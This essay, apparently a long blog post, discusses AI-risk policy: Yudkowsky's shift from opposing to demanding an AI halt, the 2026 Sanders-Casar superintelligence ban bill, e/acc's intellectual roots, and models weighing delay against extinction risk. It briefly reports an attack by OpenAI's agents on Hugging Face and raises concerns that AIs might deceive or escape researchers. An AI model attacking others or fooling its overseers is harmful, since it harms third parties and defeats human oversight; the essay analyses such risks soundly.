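In 2000, Yudkowsky published a plan along with a rule against holding back any technology. The table compares both with what he later asked for in Time magazine.

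| | Yudkowsky in 2000 | Yudkowsky in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back AI | Never, by anyone | Everywhere and indefinitely |
| Exceptions | You may fight a project that moves against yours | None, even for armies; perhaps narrow systems for biology |
| If a state restricts AI and you disagree | Move the project abroad or go underground | Expect an airstrike |
| Fear of war | A reason to build AI sooner | A smaller danger than AI |
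| Whose judgement to trust | The developers' | The public's, over the industry's |

A team that followed Yudkowsky's 2000 plan today would be the kind of rogue project he asked governments to destroy in his 2023 article. His reversal is a little less complete than it looks, because he had always supported stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In a sense, he has moved AI from the category of ordinary technologies to the same category as nuclear weapons.

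His most important old argument against bans was that only law-abiding countries would obey one, and he now has a decent reply. In 2000 he expected a small team to run a seed AI on rented computers. Today's leading models instead need specialised chips that few companies can make, housed in enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. This also answers his point to Horgan about ubiquitous computers, since most of them are useless for training a leading model.

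A determined great power could still defy a ban. Yudkowsky's answer is partly force and partly persuasion. He thinks China would have the same reason to stop as the United States, provided the Americans showed that they weren't seeking an advantage. But that works only if both governments believe superintelligence would kill them, and neither has acted as if it does. Better algorithms would also make the ban harder to enforce. If training a dangerous model takes fewer chips each year, the cap has to keep falling, and inspectors would eventually have to check ordinary offices. The proposed ban on publishing research is meant to slow these improvements in algorithms. Max More, who thinks that stopping AI would take a worldwide authoritarian regime, would presumably cite the publication ban as proof.

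The old argument also said that a ban puts the technology in worse hands. The title of the book is the reply to that. If *anyone* builds it, everyone dies, so there are no better hands. This changes the value of a leaky ban too. Suppose ten projects each have a 5% chance per year of reaching superintelligence. The chance that at least one gets there in a given year is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

and the average wait is about two and a half years. If a ban stops nine of the ten, the chance falls to 5% and the average wait rises to twenty years. In 2000 Yudkowsky would have called this a failure, because the tenth project might belong to a dictator. If the dictator's machine is no deadlier than a democracy's, the world has gained more than seventeen years. The numbers are invented, but the point holds for any ban that stops most projects, as long as you accept the title.

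He had also argued that delay would only leave humanity with the same options later. He now says that humanity would use thirty more years to learn how to build AI safely. This is an odd answer from someone who has lost faith in his own institute's research, but part of his reply is that artificially enhanced researchers might solve what MIRI couldn't.

No one has really answered his warning that a law against one technology would expand to cover related ones. In Time he considered exempting AI systems built only for biology, then said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. He seems to think a ban is worth having even if it spreads.

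Yudkowsky also hasn't answered his own earlier argument for a truce between technologists who fear each other's work. He no longer doubts his judgement about AI, but somebody equally sure that genetic engineering will end the world could demand the same worldwide powers on the same grounds. He would have to say that their argument is worse than his. Perhaps it is, but Nonsuppression was meant to be a rule that anyone could apply in advance, without first judging whose argument is better.

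### A halt or safer building?

Many people who share Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence disagree with his policy. Alexander describes two main plans. In Plan A, the world agrees to a pause, ideally for decades, and uses it for alignment research or for making people more intelligent. Plan C is the fallback if that fails. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts, perhaps two or six months. They spend that time on alignment, with help from nearly superintelligent AIs, and release the result just before a careless rival catches up.

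Alexander thinks Plan A offers the better chance of survival and that people should work hard for it, but he objects to abandoning the backup. He criticizes an attitude he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that careful companies must stop now even if everyone else keeps racing, and that their employees should quit. He complains that newer members of the movement don't know that anyone ever took Plan C seriously, or suspect it is an accelerationist trick.

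The disagreement comes down to how good the backup is. Say that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if there is a global pause, and that the chance of getting one is 10%. Without a pause, survival is 30% likely if careful companies are in front and 5% likely if they have quit. With the careful companies still racing, the total is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%

If they quit, the chance of a global pause has to rise from 10% to 40% just to bring the overall chance of a good outcome back to 35%, which is a large effect to expect from a gesture. But suppose the chance of a good outcome without a pause is 1% with careful companies and zero without them, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Then quitting improves the overall odds if it raises the chance of a pause from 10% to a little over 11%.

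Yudkowsky and his allies doubt the backup plan of using AIs to solve alignment. It needs AIs that are clever enough to do the work but not yet dangerous, and nobody can reliably tell whether such AIs are being honest about their solutions. Supporters reply that researchers could learn more in a few months with such systems than in decades without them. Amodei has delayed Anthropic's next model but still rejects a general pause as infeasible.

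In late 2026, support for halting AI development has been growing, at least among people who expect superintelligence very soon. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants a pause or "aggressive pacing" within the same period. He would press the AI companies and the state of California for it, and turn to Washington only after an incident about ten times worse than the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that summer. He also wants some people to keep working on alignment in case superintelligence arrives anyway, so he doesn't fit entirely on either side, and I suspect the same is true of most of the movement.

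### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). When he went to California in February to talk to industry leaders, he had been mainly interested in working people and the economy, according to VTDigger's *Bernie heads to California to talk AI with tech leaders* (2026).

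The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, which would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to twenty years in prison. Companies could face what *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, calls "the corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements to stop superintelligence worldwide, using tools that include export controls. The bill's policy closely resembles the one in the Time article, but it does not include airstrikes.

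Yudkowsky wanted to limit computing power, which inspectors can measure. Sanders and Casar's bill would instead ban superintelligence, which their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines by ability. The definition covers any AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, and any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

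Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the libertarian objection that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That seems right about the first half of the definition. Today's models match most people at a very broad range of tasks, and it's unclear from the summary whether "human" means an ordinary person or the best expert. A narrower definition would fix this, but make it harder to know that a system was illegal before it was finished.

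Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January, but even sympathetic observers are focused on other bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) doesn't include the ban among its three "serious" proposals on frontier AI.

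All three would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take eighteen months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence may well arrive before then.

Yudkowsky's own part in this is mostly indirect. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username), a post for the book's first anniversary, mentions that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress that January. It also lists admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. But neither the announcement nor the summary of the Sanders bill mentions Yudkowsky. Sanders chose Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging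 Face attack, for a private briefing of senators on 16 September, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). He may have taken advice from Yudkowsky in private, but the public record points to other people.

Others in the safety camp do much of the talking to legislators. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that there is about a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). In Canada, one campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI has briefed more than 135 members of parliament and senators since July 2025. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual 2026) reports that over 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement.

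## Are today's accelerationists descended from the Extropians?

As the safety camp came to support a halt to AI development, a new movement formed to oppose it. Its members call it effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), and they want AI and most other technology to develop as fast as possible. There is little evidence that the movement grew out of the Extropians, though the two share many hopes. The accelerationists took more from a British philosopher with separate roots, and most of all they were reacting against Yudkowsky's camp. Much of what sounds Extropian in their talk probably reached them through their opponents.

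### Verdon and the will of the universe

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, announced effective accelerationism in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes his tweet describing it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He had a doctorate in quantum machine learning and had worked on quantum computing at Google, according to Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He founded a computer chip company, Extropic, at about the time he started the movement. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. By then the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, supported the movement.

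The movement's main founding text is by Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*; bayeslord is another pseudonym. They start from physics and end with politics. In outline:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy (energy that can still do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Living things do this, and they do more of it by copying themselves. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy.
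3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism sends resources to the useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence too.
4. The universe therefore tends towards bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
5. **So** people should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

Step 1 already goes further than the physics. The basic result behind it compares a process with the same process run backwards:

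probability forwards ÷ probability backwards = e^S

Here *S* is the entropy that the process produces, in suitable units. If *S* is 10, the process is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse. Such changes are therefore hard to undo, but the result can't be used to predict which of two different futures will happen. The physicist Jeremy England, whom Verdon and bayeslord cite, has extended the result to that question under the name "dissipative adaptation". In his version, the likelihood of each future depends on both the entropy produced and how easily matter can reach it.

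The bigger gap comes before step 5. The first four steps describe what tends to happen, while the last is about what people ought to do. A reader commenting under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. He may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that doesn't give her a reason to die.

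Verdon tried to close this gap in Steve Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (July 2026). Hsu, a physicist and podcast host, interviewed him for a documentary at Lighthaven, the rationalists' venue in Berkeley. Verdon's slogan there was "accelerate or die". He argued that people, companies and countries that slow down lose out to those that don't, so anyone who wants their family or ideas to be part of the future should speed up. This gives an individual competitor a reason to speed up, but it doesn't give all the competitors a reason to keep racing if the race itself could kill them.

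He was also inconsistent about whether the tendency needs help. He told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, then warned that the safety camp might set up a world government and stifle it. If nobody can stop progress, the movement has little to do, but if people can, they need a reason not to, and the existence of the tendency isn't one.

Verdon's reason is that capturing more free energy is itself good. He prefers this measure to happiness because he thinks it comes from the laws of physics, and he regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely you are to survive. But terrible migraines are bad for someone who will live to ninety, even though they don't signal a threat to her survival. Using physics to measure how much energy she uses doesn't show that this matters more than her headaches.

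### Can you keep only the good surprises?

The founding notes also contain an argument for markets that doesn't depend on the will of the universe. It draws on the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members differ more. Suppose half the animals in a population have one offspring each and the other half have three, for an average of two. If the offspring take after their parents, three quarters of the next generation will be the kind that has three, and the average will rise to 2.5. If every animal has two, the average stays at two. Verdon applies this to technology and wants as many people as possible trying as many things as possible.

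This is a good argument for experiments whose failures stay small. The average in the example rises because the less fertile line shrinks while the other carries on. A failure that wiped out both lines would leave nothing to improve. Hsu made a similar point to Verdon, suggesting that the safety camp would happily accept variety if it could cut the risk of the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that you can't make that trade, because the unexpected breakthroughs come from the same extremes as the disasters. That is sometimes true, but drug trials catch some of the worst medicines without stopping new ones, even if, as Max More would point out, people also die because of the delay.

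Verdon has softened a little, from favouring pure decentralisation to seeing a place for some central control, though he thinks no AI regulation is best for now. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is one company or country being far ahead of the rest in capability, and he wants open-source models and a legal right to own computing power. He also presented himself as looking for a synthesis with his hosts.

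### Did they get it from the Extropians?

Max More, who founded the Extropian movement, thinks e/acc draws on its ideas. In October 2024 he published an essay on e/acc, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted his summary of it. He finds "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several Singularitarian writers. He criticises the injunction to follow the will of the universe, but concludes that e/acc is more right than wrong and proposes his own version, "long/acc", aimed at longer lives. More knows the Extropian movement as well as anybody, but founders tend to recognise their own ideas in other people's work. If nobody has acknowledged the influence, it is also hard to tell whether there was any.

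Giulio Prisco, who became an Extropian in the 1990s, had a similar reaction. He wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him the same feeling, and that it was about everything the Extropian mailing lists used to discuss, including nanotechnology, mind uploading and space. He was thinking of adding "e/acc" to his description of himself. So at least one Extropian welcomed e/acc, but only after other people had started it.

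The best evidence for a direct line is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic. The word is the adjective from "extropy", and More's newsletter is called *Extropic Thoughts*. But a physicist could coin the word independently, since it is the obvious opposite of "entropic" and Verdon's chips are supposed to exploit thermodynamics. The funding announcement that Turing Church quotes explains the company in those terms. Verdon could also have picked up the word without reading any Extropian philosophy. Wired profiled the Extropians in 1994, and Kevin Kelly, who helped found the magazine, wrote about extropy in 2009. I suspect Verdon had seen the word somewhere, but that would not show that he learned his politics from Max More.

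Other evidence counts against direct descent. In their founding notes, Verdon and bayeslord cite England, Fisher and the investor Balaji Srinivasan. In the long interview with Hsu, Verdon talks about the neuroscientist Karl Friston, Stephen Wolfram and Richard Feynman. He doesn't mention the Extropians in either. The notes also say that e/acc has no special loyalty to biological life, "in contrast to transhumanism". More says this contrast is wrong, and the Extropian Principles, in which the Extropians looked forward to people merging with machines and becoming posthuman, support him. The mistake suggests that Verdon and bayeslord hadn't learned from the Principles.

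One exchange in the interview suggests the same thing. Hsu tried to remember whether he had ever met a "doomer" who was an absolute free-market libertarian, and thought perhaps not. Verdon called this an interesting correlation. Neither mentioned that Yudkowsky had once traced his own movement to anarcho-capitalism, or that the argument about AI risk had developed on a libertarian mailing list.

The two movements also disagree about death. Extropians wanted to live indefinitely, and many cared about this more than anything else. Verdon would happily upload his mind but says he doesn't need to live forever. He told Hsu that if immortality were the best evolutionary strategy, we would already be immortal. Max More could fairly object that evolution doesn't optimize for happiness or wisdom. A movement descended from the Extropians might well reject many of their ideas, but it would be odd for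 it to drop this one so casually.

The Extropians and the accelerationists also took opposite sides on entropy. The Extropians named themselves after its opposite, extropy, which Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes as an escape from death. Verdon and bayeslord think the universe favours creatures that produce entropy faster. The two ideas are compatible as physics, because a living thing keeps itself orderly by exporting disorder to its surroundings, but their emphasis is very different. In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, a commenter imagines a hard-core accelerationist who thinks entropy is the true goal of the universe, and that humans rebelled against it when they started wanting love and friendship.

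### Nick Land and the British accelerationists

Verdon and bayeslord do name one accelerationist, Nick Land, noting in a footnote that he also viewed capitalism as a form of intelligence. Verdon described himself as "Landian" in this sense to John Greer, who was making the documentary with Hsu. Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he and a few others ran a research group called the Ccru. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls their work a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism. That is a useful description, but it doesn't mean the group got its ideas from the Extropians. Land drew mainly on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari and on cyberpunk fiction. He wanted technology and capital to keep developing beyond humanity, whereas the Extropians planned to live to enjoy the future themselves.

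The critic Benjamin Noys, not Land's group, coined the word "accelerationism", more than ten years before he wrote *The Corpse of Accelerationism*. In that work, Noys (2025) defines accelerationism as a movement that embraces technology to break through to a future after capitalism, and he finds few of its members left. The movement he describes was mostly the left-wing branch. Verdon has kept the name and the enthusiasm for technology, but he wants capitalism to continue.

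The vocabulary clearly borrows from Land. The founding notes describe a hoped-for "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the opening of Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown". Verdon also talks constantly about "hyperstition", the Ccru's word for a fiction that makes itself come true. He thinks people who obsess over AI doom will bring it about, much as a driver steers towards whatever they are looking at. The same reasoning would rule out warning people that a bridge might collapse, though he is right that a vivid idea can inspire somebody to build the thing it describes.

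Using a term doesn't prove that someone has read its source. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), for example, describes a chat with Anthropic's Claude in which hyperstition came up. But the founding notes name Land and no Extropians. According to The New Atlantis, some people in the technology industry had started reading him after the public turned against them in 2016, so by 2022 his work was easy to come across.

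The two lines may connect further back. Vinge published his paper on the Singularity in 1993, a year before "Meltdown", and Land may have taken the word "singularity" from him or from the same science fiction the Extropians were reading. If so, Verdon inherited one Extropian word through Land's work at Warwick.

### A movement made to oppose another

Reaction against "doomers" explains more about today's accelerationists than either of the other lines. The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on "effective altruism", and Lonsdale says in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that it started as a counterforce to "doomer" and degrowth movements. Verdon gives a similar account. When he came to the Bay Area, he thought every AI lab was a doomer lab. He had also noticed that social media pushes any debate towards two extremes, so he looked for the "antipodal point"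 to the dominant view and invented a character to argue for it, though his own opinions lay somewhere in between. He told Greer that a careful post takes ages to write and nobody reads it, while he can write a hundred short ones in a day.

This is a very clear statement that the movement took its position from its opponents, so the posts are a poor guide to what its founders believe. According to The New Atlantis, both Verdon and bayeslord have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, as long as fear doesn't direct the technology.

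Verdon could have picked up much of the Extropian agenda without ever hearing of the Extropians, by disagreeing with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The two argued about superintelligence on the Extropian list in the 1990s and later brought the subject to a much larger audience. Verdon's objections cover the same ground. He worries about a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single power in control of everything, and accuses Anthropic of being obsessed with building one. He also rejects the idea of an AI that improves itself overnight, because he thinks it ignores the physical limits on computing.

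Many people who joined had nothing to do with AI, and reaction to the safety camp doesn't explain why they did. The New Atlantis has a better explanation. Technologists had spent years hearing that their industry had damaged elections and teenagers' mental health, and many had lost their confidence. Effective accelerationists told them that building things was good.

### Whom does Andreessen cite?

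Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) treats it as his attempt to speak for effective accelerationism. At the end of the manifesto, he lists more than fifty "patron saints" and recommends their work in place of footnotes, so it is fairly easy to see where he thinks his ideas come from.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord come first on Andreessen's list. Land is also on it, and Andreessen's text credits him with the idea of a "techno-capital machine". *Superhuman Fantasies* quotes Andreessen's belief that this machine never stops and "spirals continuously upward". The people on the list closest to the Extropian circle are Kurzweil, who co-founded the Singularity Summit, and Kelly. Max More, Vinge and Moravec aren't on it.

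Many of the other names would have been familiar to any Extropian. Andreessen lists the economist Friedrich Hayek, as well as David Friedman, whose case for a society without a state was on More's reading list. He also lists John Galt, the fictional hero of *Atlas Shrugged*, another book on More's list. Both movements admire Friedrich Nietzsche. According to Philosophy for Life, the first issue of *Extropy* asked readers whether they wanted to be an Übermensch. Andreessen borrows Nietzsche's contempt for the "Last Man", who wants only comfort.

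The two movements seem to have developed separately from the same books. American libertarians were passing these books around long before either movement existed, and someone who reads them and then gets excited about computers may well end up with opinions like More's. Andreessen's manifesto is in some ways closer to the Extropians' views than Verdon's notes are, since he expects machines to make people more capable and shows little interest in replacing them.

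### Old passages beside new ones

| Extropians and singularitarians | Accelerationists | Likeliest reason for the likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Max More, 1996: prices carry more information than any committee could collect | Jezos and bayeslord: information decays on its way to the top, so central control fails | A shared source |
| Mike Lorrey, 1998: the Singularity is a horizon that recedes as you approach | Verdon, 2026: it looks like a sudden break only from outside | The same metaphor, found twice |
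| Yudkowsky, 1996: a greater mind would probably find the right goal | Jezos and bayeslord: have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" | The same kind of hope, on different grounds |

The first likeness comes from Hayek, who argued in the 1940s that no planner could gather the scattered knowledge that prices sum up. More's *spontaneous order* applies this idea, and Verdon and bayeslord reach the same conclusion in the language of control theory. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks this is also where the accelerationists differ most from the safety camp, and that the main question is whether you expect markets to keep AI aligned with people.

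The second pair is almost certainly a coincidence. Verdon told Hsu that the Singularity is a "coordinate singularity", a term from the physics of black holes. From far away, the edge of a black hole looks like a place where the equations break down, but someone falling through it would notice nothing special. Lorrey had used a similar image in a mailing-list message when Verdon was a child. Anyone who knows some physics and doubts that the Singularity will be a sudden break in history is likely to think of the comparison, because physicists use the same word.

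The third pair is the most interesting because the reasoning is so similar. The young Yudkowsky thought programmers didn't need to work out what was good, since a superintelligence would do it for them. Verdon and bayeslord think nobody needs to steer civilisation towards a good future, since competition will do it. They say there is no need to worry about "zombie" superintelligences, which have no inner life, because conscious minds will have the evolutionary advantage. They give no evidence for this, and the reverse is easy to imagine, since a mind that feels nothing might waste less energy.

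Bostrom told the Extropians in 1998 that a brilliant mind could have worthless goals, and Yudkowsky eventually gave up his own version of the hope. Verdon and bayeslord may know Bostrom's objection and think competition answers it. But their notes read as though they had come to the hope unaware that people had argued about it for years.

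## How do the two sides weigh the cost of delay?

The daily death toll is a simpler reason than Verdon's physics to want superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky appealed to it in 2000, and Max More still does. Accelerationists and the safety camp make the same calculation, comparing the deaths from waiting with the deaths from hurrying.

### What a year costs

If superintelligence would end death, a year's delay would allow about 55 million deaths, at 150,000 a day, or roughly 0.7% of a population of 8 billion. For someone who counts only the people now alive, the delay is worth it only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

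That is slightly unfair to delay, because the machine might not end ageing, or might kill the same people sooner. To allow for this, let *d* be the share of people who die in a year and *p* the chance of extinction if someone launches a superintelligence now. Let *a* be the chance that a superintelligence ends death if it spares humanity, and *r* the fraction of the extinction risk that a year of research removes. Waiting a year is then worth it, roughly, if

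*r* × *p* > *d* × *a* × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the fall in extinction risk, and the right side is the share of people who die during the wait but whom the machine would have saved.

| Extinction risk if launched now | Cut needed from a year's wait | The cut as a share of the risk | The same share if the chance of ending death is only 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 points | 68% | 34% |
| 5% | 0.65 points | 13% | 6.5% |
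| 20% | 0.55 points | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.34 points | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.07 points | 0.08% | 0.04% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should wait a year only if research in that time would remove two thirds of the risk, which is a lot to expect from one year, while someone who puts it at 90% should wait even if the research would remove only a thousandth of it. These two people can want opposite policies even if they agree completely about the value of life and the prospects for curing ageing.

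Faster alignment research can make the best wait longer or shorter. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and superintelligence would certainly end death. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting isn't worth it. At 10% a year the best wait is about eleven years, and at 50% it is about four, because the work is soon done. So a person who thinks alignment research is hopeless can agree with the accelerationists about timing, unless they also think the risk is very high.

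### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom considered a much larger cost of delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He imagined that humanity had colonised the local supercluster of galaxies and was running human minds on computers powered by its stars. His estimate of how many people could live there at once was

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations a second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations a second per mind = 10³⁸ people

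If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. Even counting only biological humans living around those stars, he estimated the loss at about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

This looks like the best argument for haste anyone has ever made, but Bostrom concluded that people who accept it should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the good future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of

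1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, so the answer would still be ten million years even if Bostrom's 10³⁸ were wrong by a factor of a trillion. His phrase "astronomical waste" has since shifted in meaning. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use it for the loss from extinction, which is the second half of his argument, rather than the loss from delay.

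You can care about future generations much less than this and still reach a different answer from someone who ignores them. If all future people together matter *F* times as much as everyone now alive, the left side of the first formula becomes *r* × *p* × (1 + *F*), as long as the delay itself does those future people almost no harm. If *F* is 1, the cut needed at a 20% risk falls from 0.55 points to 0.27. If *F* is 9, it falls to about 0.05.

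Even someone who puts the far future first shouldn't delay advanced AI forever, because a war or an engineered plague could end humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting stops being worth it once the AI risk falls to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 28 years. This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's old argument about nanotechnology. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied the same trade-off and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish actors should accept larger risks, and worried that sharing safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger.

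### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In early 2026 Bostrom returned to the interests of people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which surprised many readers who knew him for his warnings about AI. He objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette and instead compares our situation to that of a heart patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's title by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

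His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. The figure depends heavily on the prize. If superintelligence only raised the 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

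Bostrom next asked how long to delay launch while research makes the machine safer, since the real choice isn't between launching now and never launching. These are some of his answers, before he adds any complications.

| Risk that research removes each year | Wait if the risk is 5% now | 20% now | 50% now | 80% now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
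| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of these waits are far shorter than the decades Yudkowsky wants, partly because Bostrom assumes that everybody has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. He sets it at 2.5% to get 40 years of remaining life. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most deaths come late in life, so about a third as many people would die during a short delay as his model implies.

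With a 20% risk and 10% annual progress, using a death rate of 0.8% in his formula lengthens the wait from eight months to eleven years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but even at 1% the wait is nearly nine years. A low risk or very slow research still favours an early launch, but the wait often grows from a few months to several years.

The answers also move around a good deal when he changes what people value. Take a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year:

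- In the basic model, the best plan is to launch at once.
- If people care 3% less about each later year, they should wait 29 years.
- If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch at once again.
- If extra years are worth less to people who already have many, they should wait about four years.

None of these assumptions is unreasonable. Bostrom rightly told readers not to fixate on the numbers, but that leaves less support for his confident comparison with surgery.

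His more detailed model divides the wait into two phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have AGI itself, he expects a burst of progress, with risk falling at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve. After that, progress slows. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI sooner than planned and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

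This is close to Legg's old argument for learning from a real system. It works only if researchers can study the machine without it escaping or fooling them, and can then stop. At a 20% risk, someone who expects the burst might hurry, but someone who expects a competitor to launch the next week would want to take the time earlier.

### What about everyone else?

Most of the published criticism focused on Bostrom's decision to count only existing people. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his own thinking on AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that the analysis leaves out what those people want for later generations. He suspects that the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life.

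Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out both. Bostrom replied that he had considered families, and that the reason to wait for the sake of grandchildren may roughly cancel the reason to hurry for the sake of grandparents. His reply doesn't address people who simply want humanity to continue.

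Another commenter tested how much this matters. He supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. At a 20% risk with 10% annual progress, they would then wait eleven years instead of eight months, using Bostrom's own death rate. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction from 19% to 6%. It's hard to call that much of a sacrifice. (The same commenter caught an error in Bostrom's results, where a wait of 14 years should have been 31.)

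Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the narrow focus made the conclusion inevitable. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose an alchemist in 1500 had a potion with a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of killing them all. Drinking it would have raised life expectancy to 140 years, but very probably nobody alive today would have been born.

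Bostrom agreed that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as the whole truth. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each get some weight in a "moral parliament", and he thinks it is useful to work out what each implies. He also noted that governments spend little on the distant future. A commenter on his side cited a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. That is decent evidence that most people's *F* is small, but not that it is zero, and an *F* of 1 already halves the safety gain needed to justify a year's delay.

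Some critics worried about outcomes other than long life and extinction. One, who posts as cousin_it, fears that powerful people will align AI to themselves and rule everyone else permanently. Another asked why the whole world would get the medicine. Bostrom's model can account for that worry by lowering *a*, but it doesn't allow for the outcome cousin_it fears, where a launch leaves people worse off than dead.

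When losses are counted in years of life, lowering *a*, the chance of a cure, does little to help the case for delay unless the cure becomes quite unlikely. Most of what extinction destroys is then the chance of a 1,400-year life, so a less likely cure reduces the loss from extinction as well as the loss from waiting. Cutting *a* from 100% to 50% lowers the break-even point by only about 3%. In a count of lives, by contrast, halving *a* halves the loss from waiting.

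### Who may take the gamble?

A heart patient decides about his own operation, but a decision to build superintelligence would affect 8 billion people, many of whom feel fine. Häggström thinks nobody should go ahead without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

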